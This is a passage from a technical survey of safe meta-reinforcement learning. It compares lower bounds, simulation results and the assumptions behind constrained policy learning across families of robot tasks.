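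The lower bound applies even to learners that break limits during learning, and the algorithm that never breaks them matches it up to logarithmic factors. Safe exploration therefore adds only logarithmic factors in the worst case. Requiring the returned policy to be exactly within the limit adds much more. In an appendix, Ni and Kamgarpour analyse a version that runs each candidate without mixing in $\pi_s$ and accepts violations that shrink on average. Its loss from testing candidates is of order $\sqrt{\mathcal CK}/(1-\gamma)$, without the factor $\frac{1}{\xi(1-\gamma)}$. In the example that factor is 100, so a user who tolerates an average excess of 0.1 needs 10,000 times fewer trips.

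### What earlier tasks can buy without limits

The method of reference policies comes from work on tasks without constraints. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, studied how much an agent can gain from training on tasks drawn from the same distribution as the test task. If the agent is not allowed to learn during the test task, it can fall well short of the best policy for that task, however long it trained. For example, if the reward is on the left of a fork in half of the tasks and on the right in the other half, any fixed policy earns on average half of what the best policy for each task would earn.

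When the agent can learn in the test task, their algorithm tries reference policies in order of recorded reward and discards those that earn less than recorded. Its regret over $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{\mathcal CK}$, where $\mathcal C$ is the smallest number of tasks with a total probability of at least $1-1/\sqrt K$. An agent without training has regret of order $\sqrt{|S||A|HK}$, where $H$ is the number of moves in an episode. The gain is large if a few tasks make up most of the distribution. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{\mathcal CK}$ in general, apart from logarithmic factors. One of their examples is a set of slot machines where a different machine is best in each task and all tasks are equally likely, so the agent has to try every machine.

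Another theorem bounds how much training can help in the long run. For a certain continuous family of tasks, once $K$ is large enough, even an agent that knows the task distribution exactly has at least a sixteenth of the regret of an agent that knows nothing about it. The agent's knowledge from training is fixed, but the precision it needs grows with $K$, so almost all the information it uses eventually comes from the test task. The crossover at an accuracy of 0.026 on the slippery floor has the same cause.

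That theorem does not rule out large gains when the tasks are few and clearly different. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, assume that training has fully revealed $n$ tasks and that the agent only has to identify which one it is in. They also assume that for any two tasks, there is some state and action where the next-state probabilities differ by at least $\lambda$ in total. The agent can then compare tasks in pairs, eliminate the less likely one, and use the best policy for the last task left. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the regret of this method is of order $Hn^2\log(nK)/\lambda^4$, up to further logarithmic factors. It grows very slowly with the number of episodes but quadratically with the number of tasks.

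Mutti and Tamar prove a lower bound of order $Hn\log(K)/\lambda$ under separation alone, so a factor of at least $n$ is unavoidable. In their hard tasks, many routes are almost as good as the best one but reveal little about the task. Other states do reveal it, and although visiting them reduces reward, identifying the task first is still worthwhile.

More structure weakens the dependence on $n$. If the tasks fall into clusters that the agent can tell apart, it can find the cluster and then the task within it. For 25,000 tasks in about 158 clusters of 158, this replaces the factor $n^2$ = 625 million with about 50,000. If there is always a test that splits the remaining tasks nearly in half, about 15 tests are enough to identify the task. A few revealing policies that collect all the necessary evidence, whatever the task, have a similar effect. Mutti and Tamar give the example of lighting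 a torch before crossing dark terrain.

Separation and these refinements help little when a parameter varies continuously. Neighbouring reference tasks on the slippery floor are $2\times10^{-5}$ apart in total variation, so $\lambda=4\times10^{-5}$ and $\lambda^{-4}$ is about $4\times10^{17}$. Safety limits add a further difficulty, because the action that reveals the task may be the dangerous one. A robot could find the wet cell by driving into it, but safe exploration allows that only rarely. Looking first, like lighting the torch, would be both safe and revealing. Ni and Kamgarpour leave using such structure in constrained tasks to future work.

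All of these results let the agent stay in one task for many episodes. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, studied what happens if it cannot. In a latent Markov decision process, each episode begins with a fresh draw from $n$ tasks, and the agent never finds out which one it got. They prove that finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can take at least of order

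$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac{|S||A|}{n}\Big)^n$$

episodes. For 49 states, four actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about $9\times10^9$ with five tasks and $8\times10^{14}$ with ten. The hard instance works like a combination lock. Only one sequence of $n$ actions earns a reward, and only in one of the tasks, while wrong sequences give no hint of how close they were.

The difficulty disappears if the agent is told at the end of each episode which task it was in. The regret of Kwon and colleagues' algorithm then grows only as the square root of the number of tasks. Without labels, the agent can infer the task from the episode itself if the tasks differ clearly in every state and it starts with a reasonable model of each.

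Khattar and colleagues avoid the problem more simply, because their tasks arrive one at a time and each lasts for $M$ policy updates. That gives the robot enough time to solve each building separately, from scratch if necessary, so it never has to combine evidence from visits to buildings it cannot tell apart. Knowing where one task ends and the next begins would not be enough, since an agent in a latent process also knows that every episode brings a new draw. A robot that made only one trip in each building would lose the advantage.

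The closest lower bound for sequences of tasks, by Khodak and colleagues, is of order $GV\sqrt m$, where $V$ is the spread of the tasks' solutions. It applies to convex losses without constraints, so it does not show that the dependence on $D^*$ in the bounds for TAOG and TACV is the best possible.

Of these lower bounds, only the one by Ni and Kamgarpour covers limits on cost. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors other than $\log K$.

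| Work | What the agent has to work with | Lower bound | Limits on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodak and colleagues | A sequence of tasks with convex losses | Average regret of $GV\sqrt m$ per task | No |
| Kwon and colleagues | A new, hidden task in every episode | $(\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/n)^n/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | No |
| Ye and colleagues | Unlimited training tasks, then one test task | Regret of $\sqrt{\mathcal CK}$ | No |
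| Mutti and Tamar | A complete description of $n$ separated tasks | Regret of $Hn\log(K)/\lambda$ | No |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | Free sampling of any state and action | $\xi^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-5}\,\mathcal C$ samples | Yes, for the returned policy |

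## What the simulations measured

The theorems bound the worst case, while simulations can show how much a learned starting policy helps in particular families of tasks. The published results favour learning across tasks, but most compare methods at one fixed number of tasks and updates, so they don't test the predicted rates.

### Starting policies for CRPO

Khattar and colleagues tested their method, Meta-SRL, in four simulated environments. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses an icy 4×4 grid with holes. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 2, falling into a hole incurs a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.3. Acrobot is a two-link pendulum that has to raise its tip to a certain height and incurs a cost whenever a link swings in a prohibited direction. Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional running robot, has to match a goal speed while keeping its head near a set height. Humanoid, a walking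 robot, has to move in a given direction while keeping its arms near set angles.

| Environment | Tasks | Similar tasks | Dissimilar tasks | Updates on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10 | Grids that differ from the first in one cell | Each cell is solid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 | 8 |
| Acrobot | 50 | Noise of variance 0.1 in masses, centres of gravity and limits | Noise of variance 0.3 | 5 |
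| Half-Cheetah | 100 | Goal speeds of 0.35–0.65 m/s | Goal speeds of 0–1 m/s | 10 |
| Humanoid | 250 | Directions within 45° of straight ahead | The same range | 10 |

All methods ran CRPO on the test task and differed mainly in their starting policy. The baselines were a random start, a pre-trained start copied from one earlier task, and two averages of policies. Simple averaging takes the mean of policies that CRPO learned from random starts. Follow the Average Leader (FAL) updates a mean of past policies as tasks arrive. Each method was run 10 times on the test task. In Frozen Lake, each update used five trips, and the agent learned from only 40 trips in all.

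On dissimilar tasks, Meta-SRL reached both high reward and low cost sooner than the baselines in all four environments. The pre-trained initialization reached high rewards in Acrobot and Half-Cheetah but did not meet the cost limits within the available updates.

On similar tasks, the pre-trained start did nearly as well as Meta-SRL in Frozen Lake, Acrobot and Half-Cheetah, and FAL did nearly as well in Frozen Lake and Acrobot. Copying a policy that CRPO returned does not make the bound infinite, although copying an optimal policy can. When tasks barely differ, a copy of a CRPO policy is also hard to improve on.

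The Humanoid results add little to the comparison between similar and dissimilar tasks, because the appendix gives the same range of directions for both. One entry may be a misprint, since the environment allows directions up to 90° either way. Khattar and colleagues also say that the pre-trained start performs well on the similar tasks and, two sentences later, that it fails to learn rewarding behaviour.

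In Frozen Lake, the dissimilar tasks are also harder. The similar tasks come from a grid whose cells are solid with probability 0.7, so the dissimilar ones have more holes on average. At a probability of 0.3, fewer than 6% of random grids have a hole-free route to the goal. Unless the generator discards blocked grids, the dissimilar set may include tasks where no starting policy would help much.

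In Frozen Lake, Meta-SRL starts from an average of past policies, as FAL does, but in each cell it gives more weight to policies that spent more time there. Suppose one past policy spent 30% of its time in a cell and always went up from it, while another spent 1% of its time there and chose evenly among four moves. FAL's unweighted average would go up with probability 0.625, and Meta-SRL's weighted average would go up with probability 0.98. Khattar and colleagues credit Meta-SRL's advantage over FAL to this weighting and to its adaptive step size. They changed both at once, so the runs do not show which one matters.

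Simple averaging is a weak baseline for neural networks because two networks can compute the same policy with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their parameters may then produce a quite different policy. Khattar and colleagues found large differences between the learned parameters in Half-Cheetah and suspect that these differences made the tasks interfere with each other.

### A noisy grid with an unknown task

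Ni and Kamgarpour used a 7×7 grid where a robot has to reach a goal and receives a reward of 10 for every step it stays there. Entering an unsafe cell incurs a cost of 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the limit on expected discounted cost is 1.5. A robot that enters an unsafe cell once, on its sixth move, incurs a discounted cost of 5.9, so it may do this on about a quarter of its trips. The tasks differ only in their noise level, the probability that a random move replaces the chosen one. The best policy takes a shortcut between two columns with unsafe cells when noise is low, and a detour along the edge of the grid when noise is high.

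The noise levels came from a normal distribution with mean 0.3, cut off at 0 and 0.5, and the results are averages over 10 test tasks. The baselines were Xu and Zhu's method and two single-task methods, DOPE+ and LB-SGD. DOPE+ learns a model of the grid, while LB-SGD improves its policy without one. No method ran an unsafe policy, and the new algorithm had about half the regret of the best baseline.

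Ten safe tasks are limited evidence about a whole family of tasks. Even if a quarter of the tasks in the family led to a violation, ten chosen at random would all be safe about 6% of the time.

The training phase was also easier in the simulations than it would be in general. Ni and Kamgarpour knew the model, so they computed the best policy for each reference task by linear programming and measured the distance between tasks by comparing noise levels. They used the best policy at noise level 0.5 as the common safe policy, reasoning that any policy that is safe at that level is safe at every lower level. This is plausible for a policy that steers away from unsafe cells, but it cannot hold for every policy, because a robot that tries to stay in an unsafe cell does so more reliably when there is less noise. In a family of tasks without such an ordering, a common safe policy would be harder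 to find and might not exist.

At noise level 0.5, the best policy may also use up the entire cost limit, but the theorem requires the safe policy to stay below the limit by some margin in every reference task. The test tasks were mostly less noisy, which probably gave the policy some slack.

All the methods started from this policy, so none began the test task from a better one. However, it replaced the initial policy that Xu and Zhu's method would otherwise have trained.

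The comparison leaves out a simpler method, which is to estimate the noise level directly while following the safe policy. At a noise level of 0.3, about 3,100 moves made away from the walls would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.01. DOPE+ has to learn the transitions of the whole grid. The improvement over DOPE+ shows that knowing the family of tasks helps, but not that testing reference policies one by one is a good way to use that knowledge.

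### Simulated robots and stricter counts

Xu and Zhu tested their method on three locomotion tasks (Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper) and three collision-avoidance tasks (Car-Circle, Point-Circle and Point-Button). They compared it with Cho and Sun's Meta-CPO, with Meta-CRPO, which builds on CRPO, and with a version of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) that adds a penalty on constraint cost. MAML trains an initial policy to perform well after adaptation.

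Xu and Zhu plot the average reward and the highest cost in any test task over 15 adaptation steps for Half-Cheetah and Point-Circle. The highest cost is the right quantity to check for a guarantee that covers every task. They report strict compliance with the limits, with training up to 70% faster and testing up to 50% faster. Much of the speed probably comes from the closed-form update and from training without second derivatives.

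The robots have continuous states, and the agent has to estimate costs and advantages from samples, whereas the safety proof assumes that the agent knows them. Compliance in these runs is therefore evidence that the practical algorithm can meet the safety constraints despite some estimation error, which the theorem does not establish.

Cho and Sun had earlier tested Meta-CPO on Point-Circle, Point-Button and a version of Car-Circle with extra hazards. Unusually, their test tasks lay outside the training range. In Point-Circle, the robot trained on circles with a radius of 1.0 to 1.5 and was tested on circles with a radius of 2.0 to 2.5. In Car-Circle, training used 3 to 7 hazards and a cost limit of 10, while testing used 7 to 12 hazards and a cost limit of 5.

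Meta-CPO met the tighter limit, while the baselines were unstable or failed. The baselines were CPO without meta-learning and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which ignores costs, with and without meta-learning. Each method had only three random seeds. The result is encouraging for changes that the theorems do not cover. Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee, for example, assumes that the test task comes from the training distribution.

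In *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning*, Yuan and colleagues tested their masked method on Frozen Lake, Acrobot, Half-Cheetah and Hopper. They compared it with Meta-SRL and with variants of Follow the Meta-Leader (FTML), which picks the starting point that would have worked best on all past tasks, and SAILR, which overrides actions that look too risky. These baselines separate the two halves of the masked method, since FTML is another way to choose a starting point and SAILR is another way to block unsafe actions.

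### What the curves can show about the bounds

The simulations could disprove an upper bound only by measuring a value above it, and these runs are too short for that to happen. Frozen Lake has the same number of cells and moves as the 16-cell floor, where Lemma 1's bound is about $1431D^*/\sqrt M$ with $\gamma=0.9$. After 8 updates the bound is $506D^*$, and since the largest possible total is 10, a measured value could exceed it only if $D^{*2}$ is under 0.0004. Even with the sharper constants, $D^{*2}$ has to be under 0.16.

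The lemma's step sizes are also too small to be practical for such short runs. For 8 updates and an average divergence of 1, the lemma gives a step size of about 0.001. If the reward for reaching the goal is 2, eight reward steps of that size change the odds between two moves by at most 17%. Any rapid improvement in Frozen Lake must therefore come from a good initial policy or from much larger steps.

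Khattar and colleagues plot the reward and cost of successive policies on a test task, rather than TAOG and TACV. The curves show violations during adaptation, but not how TACV depends on $M$. In the theorem, $M$ determines the step size and the tolerance, so measuring that dependence needs a separate run for each value of $M$. Khattar and colleagues also do not report the empirical similarity $\hat D^{*2}$, although they could compute it from the returned policies and the estimated visits.

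The simulation settings allow a rough prediction of how the bound changes between sets of tasks. For small changes in a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If the best policy in Half-Cheetah shifts in proportion to the goal speed, widening the range of speeds from 0.3 to 1 m/s multiplies $D^{*2}$ by about 11 and the bound by 3.3. By the same reasoning, tripling the noise variance in Acrobot multiplies the bound by 1.7. Both figures assume many tasks and small estimation errors. Khattar and colleagues compare starting policies within each set of tasks and do not check whether the optimality gap grows by similar factors between sets.

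The Frozen Lake simulation also used only ten tasks, while the add-one rule needs about 220 before its worst-case guarantee beats that of a uniform start. Meta-SRL still beat a random start after those ten tasks, so the worst-case penalty for learning a start is probably far larger than the actual penalty on grids like these.

Ni and Kamgarpour come closest to testing a rate, because they plot regret against the number of iterations, which is the $K$ in their theorem. The bound grows like $\sqrt K$ at first and linearly later. They report how the methods compare but do not fit a rate to the curve. They also use a single distribution of noise levels, so the covering number stays the same.

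Xu and Zhu's theorem concerns the spread of the tasks, whereas their plots vary the number of adaptation steps and training iterations.

### An experiment that would test the scaling

A direct test needs tasks small enough to solve exactly, so that the optimality gap and $D^{*2}$ are known. It also has to vary how similar the tasks are without changing their difficulty. One option is a 16-cell floor where the robot's first move takes it into a left or right branch of equal length. One branch is wet, and the owner allows no contact with water. If the right branch is wet in 2% of tasks, $D^{*2}$ is 0.0098. If it is wet in 13.3% of tasks, $D^{*2}$ is 0.039, four times as large, but each task is as hard as before.

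An experimenter could test both shares at each of $M=100$, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 updates per task, using sequences of 10,000 tasks. The 170 million updates would take less than two and a half hours on one processor core, at 50 microseconds each.

The step size needs particular care, because it can determine the rate that the experiment finds. Take the original six-cell floor with a cost limit so loose that it never matters. The best first move is then always right, and a policy that goes right with probability $q$ loses $0.171(1-q)$ in reward. With exact action values, each update raises the log-odds of going right by $0.171\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. Over a long run with small steps from $q_0$, the average loss is

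$$\frac1M\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}0.171\,(1-q_m)\approx\frac{(1-\gamma)(-\ln q_0)}{\alpha M}=\frac{D_0}{\alpha M}.$$

With a fixed step size, the loss is proportional to $D_0/M$, which shrinks faster than the bound. The step size that minimises CRPO's bound is proportional to $\sqrt{D_0/M}$, and with that step size, the loss is also proportional to $\sqrt{D_0/M}$, as in the theorem.

| Change | Loss with a fixed step size | Loss with the theorem's step size |
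|---|---|---|
| Four times as many updates | A quarter | Half |
| Four times the divergence | Four times | Twice |

A measured rate of $1/\sqrt M$ could result from the prescribed step size, regardless of how hard the tasks are. The experiment should include both the prescribed step size and the best step size found by tuning for each $M$.

A plot of violation against $M$ has a similar problem. With exact action values, the tolerance $\eta$ caps the violation, so if the experimenter shrinks $\eta$ as $1/\sqrt M$, the violation has to stay below a curve of that shape. A more informative measure would be the smallest tolerance at which CRPO still returns a policy in each task, averaged over the tasks. If a better start allows tighter limits, this average should fall as the tasks become more similar.

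An experimenter could measure the effect of inexactness by running the meta-learner once with the exact optimal policies and once with the policies that CRPO returns. Under Theorem 3.2, the second curve may level off higher as tasks accumulate, and more updates per task should then lower that level. The baselines should also include an initialization copied from the previous task, because it did well on similar tasks.

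The natural variable to test in Ni and Kamgarpour's bound is the number of unknown parameters. Giving horizontal and vertical moves separate noise levels enormously raises the bound on the number of trips, but a robot that estimates the noise directly would need only about twice as many moves if it makes both kinds equally often. Running both methods on the same grids would show whether the increase predicted by the covering number occurs in practice.

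Testing Xu and Zhu's bound would require a family of tasks that widens in stages. At each stage, the experimenter would set the tolerance by the theorem's formula, train a new starting policy, and record the largest excess cost in any task. When $\epsilon=0$, the permitted excess grows in proportion to the largest divergence $R$. Repeating the test with zero tolerance would show how far the family can widen before training no longer finds a starting policy that is safe in every task.

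## What the assumptions require of real task families

The bounds apply to a real robot only if its tasks meet the bounds' assumptions. Designers usually build a family of tasks by varying the settings of one simulator. Ni and Kamgarpour note that, for robot hands, designers often draw surface friction and joint damping from uniform, log-uniform or truncated normal distributions over bounded ranges. Driving and healthcare have their own simulators. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on randomised simulators and then ran them on a real race car and a real four-legged robot. These trials directly tested whether training on a family of simulated tasks prepares a robot for a real task.

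### Shared states and actions, and clear boundaries

All the theorems compare tasks state by state and action by action, so the tasks in a family must share the same state and action spaces. A family that varies one simulator meets this requirement almost automatically. Every Half-Cheetah task that Khattar and colleagues used has the same 17 state variables and six action variables, whatever its goal speed. The race car and the four-legged robot could not belong to one family, because they choose among different actions and a divergence between their policies would have no meaning.

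Varying surroundings are harder to handle. A car may have two other cars nearby or twenty, so a full description of the traffic changes in size. A designer can replace it with a fixed set of distance readings, but two different traffic situations may then produce the same readings. The theorems assume that a policy sees the whole state. A policy can still work without seeing the whole state. As and colleagues trained one to swing up a pole from camera images alone, and it met its cost limit in simulation, but the bounds do not account for this result.

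Khattar and colleagues also assume that the agent knows when a new task begins. This holds for a delivery robot that can tell it has entered another building, but a car may drive onto ice without any signal that conditions have changed. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) reviews learning under constant change and treats the number, length and order of tasks as unknown in advance.

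Missing a change can lead to a large constraint violation. Suppose the wet cell in a six-cell building moves from the right of the starting cell to above it halfway through a run of CRPO, and the limit stays at 0.2. Policies from the first half go right with probability about 0.2 and up otherwise, so after the change they enter the wet cell on about four trips out of five. If equally many policies passed the check in each half, the policy CRPO returns has an expected cost of about 0.5. More updates do not help, because half of the eligible policies are still out of date.

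Ni and Kamgarpour's test phase has a different weakness, because it permanently deletes a candidate policy once the results differ from the prediction. If the floor later becomes more slippery, the robot may already have deleted the policy that suits the new conditions.

A task must also last long enough for CRPO to finish its updates. CRPO makes $M$ updates, each with about $M$ rounds of estimation, so it needs roughly $M^2$ moves. At ten moves a second, reducing the estimation term in the bound to 10 takes 900 updates, or 22 hours. Reducing it to 1 takes 90,600 updates, or 26 years. Tomashevskiy describes the opposite extreme, where the agent gets a single trajectory from each task.

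### Positive probability for dangerous actions

Under Assumption 1 of Khattar and colleagues, the starting policy gives even dangerous actions a probability of at least $\varrho$. With $\varrho=0.01$ and one dangerous action in each state, the chance that the robot takes a dangerous action within ten steps is at least

$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 0.096.$$

If three of the four moves are dangerous, the chance is at least 26%.

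TACV counts only returned policies, so this does not contradict its bound, but safe exploration also counts the starting policy. If one action in each state incurs a cost of 1, the starting policy's expected cost is at least $\varrho/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.1 in this example. A limit of $d$ therefore requires $\varrho\le d(1-\gamma)$, and with a limit of zero no positive $\varrho$ is safe. If the damage is permanent, so that the robot incurs a cost of 1 for the first dangerous action and for every move after it, the expected cost rises from 0.1 to 0.92.

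When the limit is positive, lowering $\varrho$ increases CRPO's worst-case bound only slowly. The bound grows with the square root of the divergence from an optimal policy, which is at most $\ln(1/\varrho)$. Lowering $\varrho$ from 0.01 to $10^{-8}$ raises this maximum from 4.6 to 18.4, so the worst-case bound only doubles.

Knowing which actions should have a low probability is harder. The add-one rule starts with equal probabilities, so it gives each dangerous move a probability of 0.25 in the first building. If the starting cell has a visitation weight of 0.1 and no optimal policy makes a certain move there, the rule takes about 100,000 buildings to reduce that move's probability to 0.0001.

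A user who knows which actions are dangerous can suppress them, as the mask in *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* does. Masking an action reduces the divergence if no optimal policy uses it. But the best policy under an expected-cost limit may use a dangerous action, and suppressing that action can increase the divergence. On the original six-cell floor, the best policy goes right with probability 0.2. A starting policy that goes right with probability 0.0001 has a divergence of 0.134 from it, compared with 0.019 for an even split, so reaching the same bound takes seven times as many updates.

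Xu and Zhu need a weaker form of the assumption. Their update multiplies each starting probability by an exponential factor, so an action that starts at zero probability stays at zero. The starting policy must therefore give some probability to every action that some task will require, and still meet the limits of all tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour avoid this problem because their robot follows a complete candidate policy on some trips, so the common safe policy can rule out any number of actions.

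The trade-off is steeper for robots with continuous actions. Their policies often add normally distributed noise to a mean action. If two such policies have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means differ by $\Delta$, the KL divergence between them is $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. For $\Delta=0.3$, this is 0.5 when $\sigma=0.3$ and 50 when $\sigma=0.03$. Exploring with a tenth of the noise may be much safer, but by CRPO's formula it takes 100 times as many updates. These figures are for a single action variable, while the Humanoid task has 17.

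### Similarity between optimal policies

The task similarity $D^{*2}$ compares optimal policies, which can change abruptly when a task barely changes. Take a task with one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. In half of the tasks, $a$ earns 0.501 per move and $b$ earns 0.5, and in the other half the rewards are swapped. The optimal policy always chooses $a$ in the first group and always $b$ in the second. The best common start splits evenly, so

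$$D^{*2}=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{0.5}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{0.5}=\ln2\approx0.69.$$

This is the largest value possible with two actions, although the rewards differ by only 0.001. The distance between models that Ni and Kamgarpour use is also 0.001.

Large changes in the dynamics can have no effect on $D^{*2}$. Suppose a robot can either try to move to its charging station or wait. In one task every attempt succeeds, and in another only one attempt in ten does. The distance between the models is 0.9, but the best policy in both tasks is to keep trying, so $D^{*2}=0$.

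In the example with two rewards, the bound is far too pessimistic. With $\gamma=0.9$, Lemma 1 requires about $4.4\times10^8$ updates per task to guarantee an optimality gap of 0.01. But every policy has a gap of at most $0.001/(1-\gamma)=0.01$, even with no learning.

A small change to CRPO's proof removes this problem. The identity at the start of the proof holds for any comparison policy, and the later steps only require that policy to satisfy the constraints. The meta-learner can therefore target any safe policy whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. The optimality gap is then at most $\epsilon$ plus CRPO's usual bound, with the divergence measured from the nearly optimal policy. If $\epsilon=0.01$ in the example, always choosing $a$ meets this condition in every task, and the divergence is zero. A more useful measure of similarity would be the smallest average divergence from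 *nearly* optimal safe policies to a common initial policy.

By that measure, families that vary only the dynamics may be quite similar. As and colleagues trained one policy for a range of dynamics and tested it on different dynamics. In simulated walking, running and racing tasks, its reward was competitive with the best achievable on the test dynamics. If one policy is nearly optimal across a family, a meta-learner that starts from it incurs almost no divergence and has little to gain from adapting.

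Tasks in a family can also have different goals. No single policy can match a goal speed of 0.1 m/s in one Half-Cheetah task and 1 m/s in another unless the goal is part of the state. Khattar and colleagues expect real tasks to have optimal policies that are not very similar, and they regard Meta-SRL's results on dissimilar tasks as a promising sign for real use, but their results do not show what values of $D^{*2}$ are typical.

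Distance between models has the opposite weakness, because it separates tasks that call for nearly the same behaviour. Ni and Kamgarpour's 7×7 grid gives a rough idea of how much this matters. After rescaling so that no cost exceeds 1, the limit is 0.15, so no policy can have a margin above 0.15, and Theorem 4.2 requires a radius of at most $0.15/1538\approx0.0001$. A random move coincides with the chosen one a quarter of the time, so changing the noise level by $\Delta$ moves the model by $0.75\Delta$. Each reference task therefore covers a noise interval of about 0.00026, and covering all noise levels from 0 to 0.5 takes at least 1,900 reference tasks, even though the good routes are of only two kinds, a shortcut and a detour.

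### Test tasks outside the training distribution

Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee assumes that the test task comes from the training distribution, and they leave distribution shift to future work. Xu and Zhu's reward bound is an average over the same distribution, and their safety bound covers only tasks in the family. Even a change in how often each task occurs can matter. For example, a list of reference tasks may leave out a type of building that makes up 2% of the training family. If the robot then moves to a city where 20% of buildings are of that type, the guarantee doesn't hold for those buildings.

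Trials by As and colleagues show a more basic failure. Their baseline was domain randomisation, which trains one policy on simulators with randomly drawn physical settings and requires its average cost across them to stay within the limit. The trained policies stayed within the limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on the real race car and four-legged robot.

One cause is averaging. If a policy costs nothing in half of the simulators and 0.4 in the other half, it meets a limit of 0.2 on average, but a real robot that resembles the second half incurs 0.4. The other cause is that every simulator is somewhat wrong. As and colleagues bound the real cost by

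$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le\mathbb E_z\big[C_z(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_z\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)}\big[D_W(P_z,P_{\text{real}})(s,a)\big],$$

where $z$ stands for the simulator's settings and the second expectation covers the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which we would have to shift one distribution of next states to turn it into the other. $L_C$ limits how fast the expected future cost can change from one state to a nearby one.

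The real dynamics are unknown in advance, so SPiDR estimates the error from how much several simulators, each with its own settings, differ in their predictions of the next state. It adds a multiple of the variance of these predictions to the cost, so the policy avoids situations where they differ. SPiDR met the limits on both robots, over five trials with the car and ten with the four-legged robot. The four-legged robot completed every trial without falling, whereas an earlier robust method, RAMU, succeeded in only 12% of trials with its default settings.

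The safety theorem for SPiDR assumes that the added cost is at least as large as the effect of the true error. The added cost is a multiple of the disagreement among simulators, so it can be too small. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, they can agree while being wrong, and the added cost is then zero. SPiDR did cope with some omissions in a test between two race-car simulators. The training simulator lacked effects present in the test simulator, and SPiDR was the only method that met the limit.

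How much error a guarantee allows also depends on the choice of distance. Ni and Kamgarpour measure differences in dynamics by total variation, which doesn't account for how far apart two outcomes are. If a change in friction makes a deterministic robot stop a millimetre further on, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if it had stopped in another room. A continuous range of friction values then has an infinite covering number, because no two of those tasks are close. They prove that the covering number is finite only if the model varies continuously with its parameters, and this robot's model does not vary continuously in total variation.

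Random noise in the robot's movements makes the covering number finite, but the simulator must still be very accurate. Suppose the end position of each move is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a slack of 0.1, the permitted distance of about 0.0005 requires the simulator to predict the average end position to within 0.013 mm. The Wasserstein bound allows an error of about 11 mm if the expected future cost changes by at most 1 per metre. Near the edge of a staircase, where a difference of one centimetre can make the robot fall, $L_C$ is much larger and most of this advantage disappears.

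Khattar and colleagues assume no task distribution, and their tasks may arrive in any order. For drifting tasks, however, the dynamic bound is useful only if the best starting point changes slowly. Many of the methods in Tomashevskiy's review also rely on slow change, and one requires a budget for the total change in advance. Tomashevskiy warns that slow adaptation can be unsafe when conditions change fast, for example if a self-driving car takes too long to adjust and crashes.

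Even slow drift adds up. If the noise level on the 7×7 grid rises by 0.0001 from one task to the next, the model moves by 0.000075 each time. After seven tasks, the theorem no longer guarantees the safety of a policy that began with a slack of 0.1, although the policy may well remain safe for much longer.

The limits can also change, and designers can usually specify them only for the first tasks. Tomashevskiy gives the example of a speed limit of 40 miles per hour chosen for a test environment. A safe speed may be much lower off-road, and on a highway a car going 40 may endanger faster traffic. All the theorems take the limit $d$ as given. If the correct limit is 0.1 lower, the true violation can exceed the bound by 0.1, and further learning does not reduce this difference.

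### A common safe policy with a known margin

Xu and Zhu assume that one policy meets the limits of every task, and Ni and Kamgarpour also assume that it does so with a margin $\xi$. As and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that some policy meets the limit on average over the simulators, even with a penalty added for disagreement between them. Such policies existed for both of their robots, which is encouraging for families that vary only the dynamics. But wider randomisation makes the simulators disagree more, which raises the penalty and leaves fewer policies within the limit. If none is left, the only remedies As and colleagues see are a better simulator or safe learning on the real system.

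Whether a common safe policy exists depends heavily on what the robot can sense. If a path forks and the dangerous branch varies between tasks, no fixed policy can be safe in every task under a strict limit when the robot can't see the danger. If the state also includes the obstacle's location, the single rule "take the branch without the obstacle" may be safe in all of the same tasks. Belief-based policies, as in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, extend this idea to dangers that the robot can infer.

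Insulin dosing is a hard case because withholding insulin harms anyone with type 1 diabetes, but a dose that suits one person can cause dangerously low blood sugar in another. A policy that reads blood sugar often and gives small corrections might keep everyone within loose limits, but with strict limits the margin could easily be zero.

A user can test a candidate policy on tasks drawn from the simulator. If the policy keeps the margin in each of 3,000 random tasks, the user can be 95% confident that it does so in at least 99.9% of the family, provided that the cost measurements are accurate. Ni and Kamgarpour require the margin in every task, which no finite number of tests can establish, although 99.9% may be enough in practice.

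A smaller margin than expected requires many more samples. In a family with one uniformly distributed parameter, a margin of 0.02 instead of 0.1 requires five times as many reference tasks and 25 times as many samples for each, or 125 times as many samples in all.

The table omits Assumption 4 of Khattar and colleagues, which concerns the outcome of a CRPO run rather than how tasks are related.

| Assumption | Who needs it | Where it plausibly holds | Where it fails | Effect on the bound |
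|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same states and actions | All the theorems that compare tasks | One robot with varied physics or goals | Robots with different bodies | Divergences and distances have no meaning |
| Known boundaries and long tasks | Khattar and colleagues | A robot that works in one building for weeks | A car that drives onto ice | Outdated policies add violations that more updates do not remove |
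| Every action has probability at least $\varrho$ | Khattar and colleagues; in a weaker form, Xu and Zhu | Mistakes are cheap and reversible | Limits of zero, permanent damage | Infinite if the start rules out a needed action; otherwise the start itself may be unsafe |
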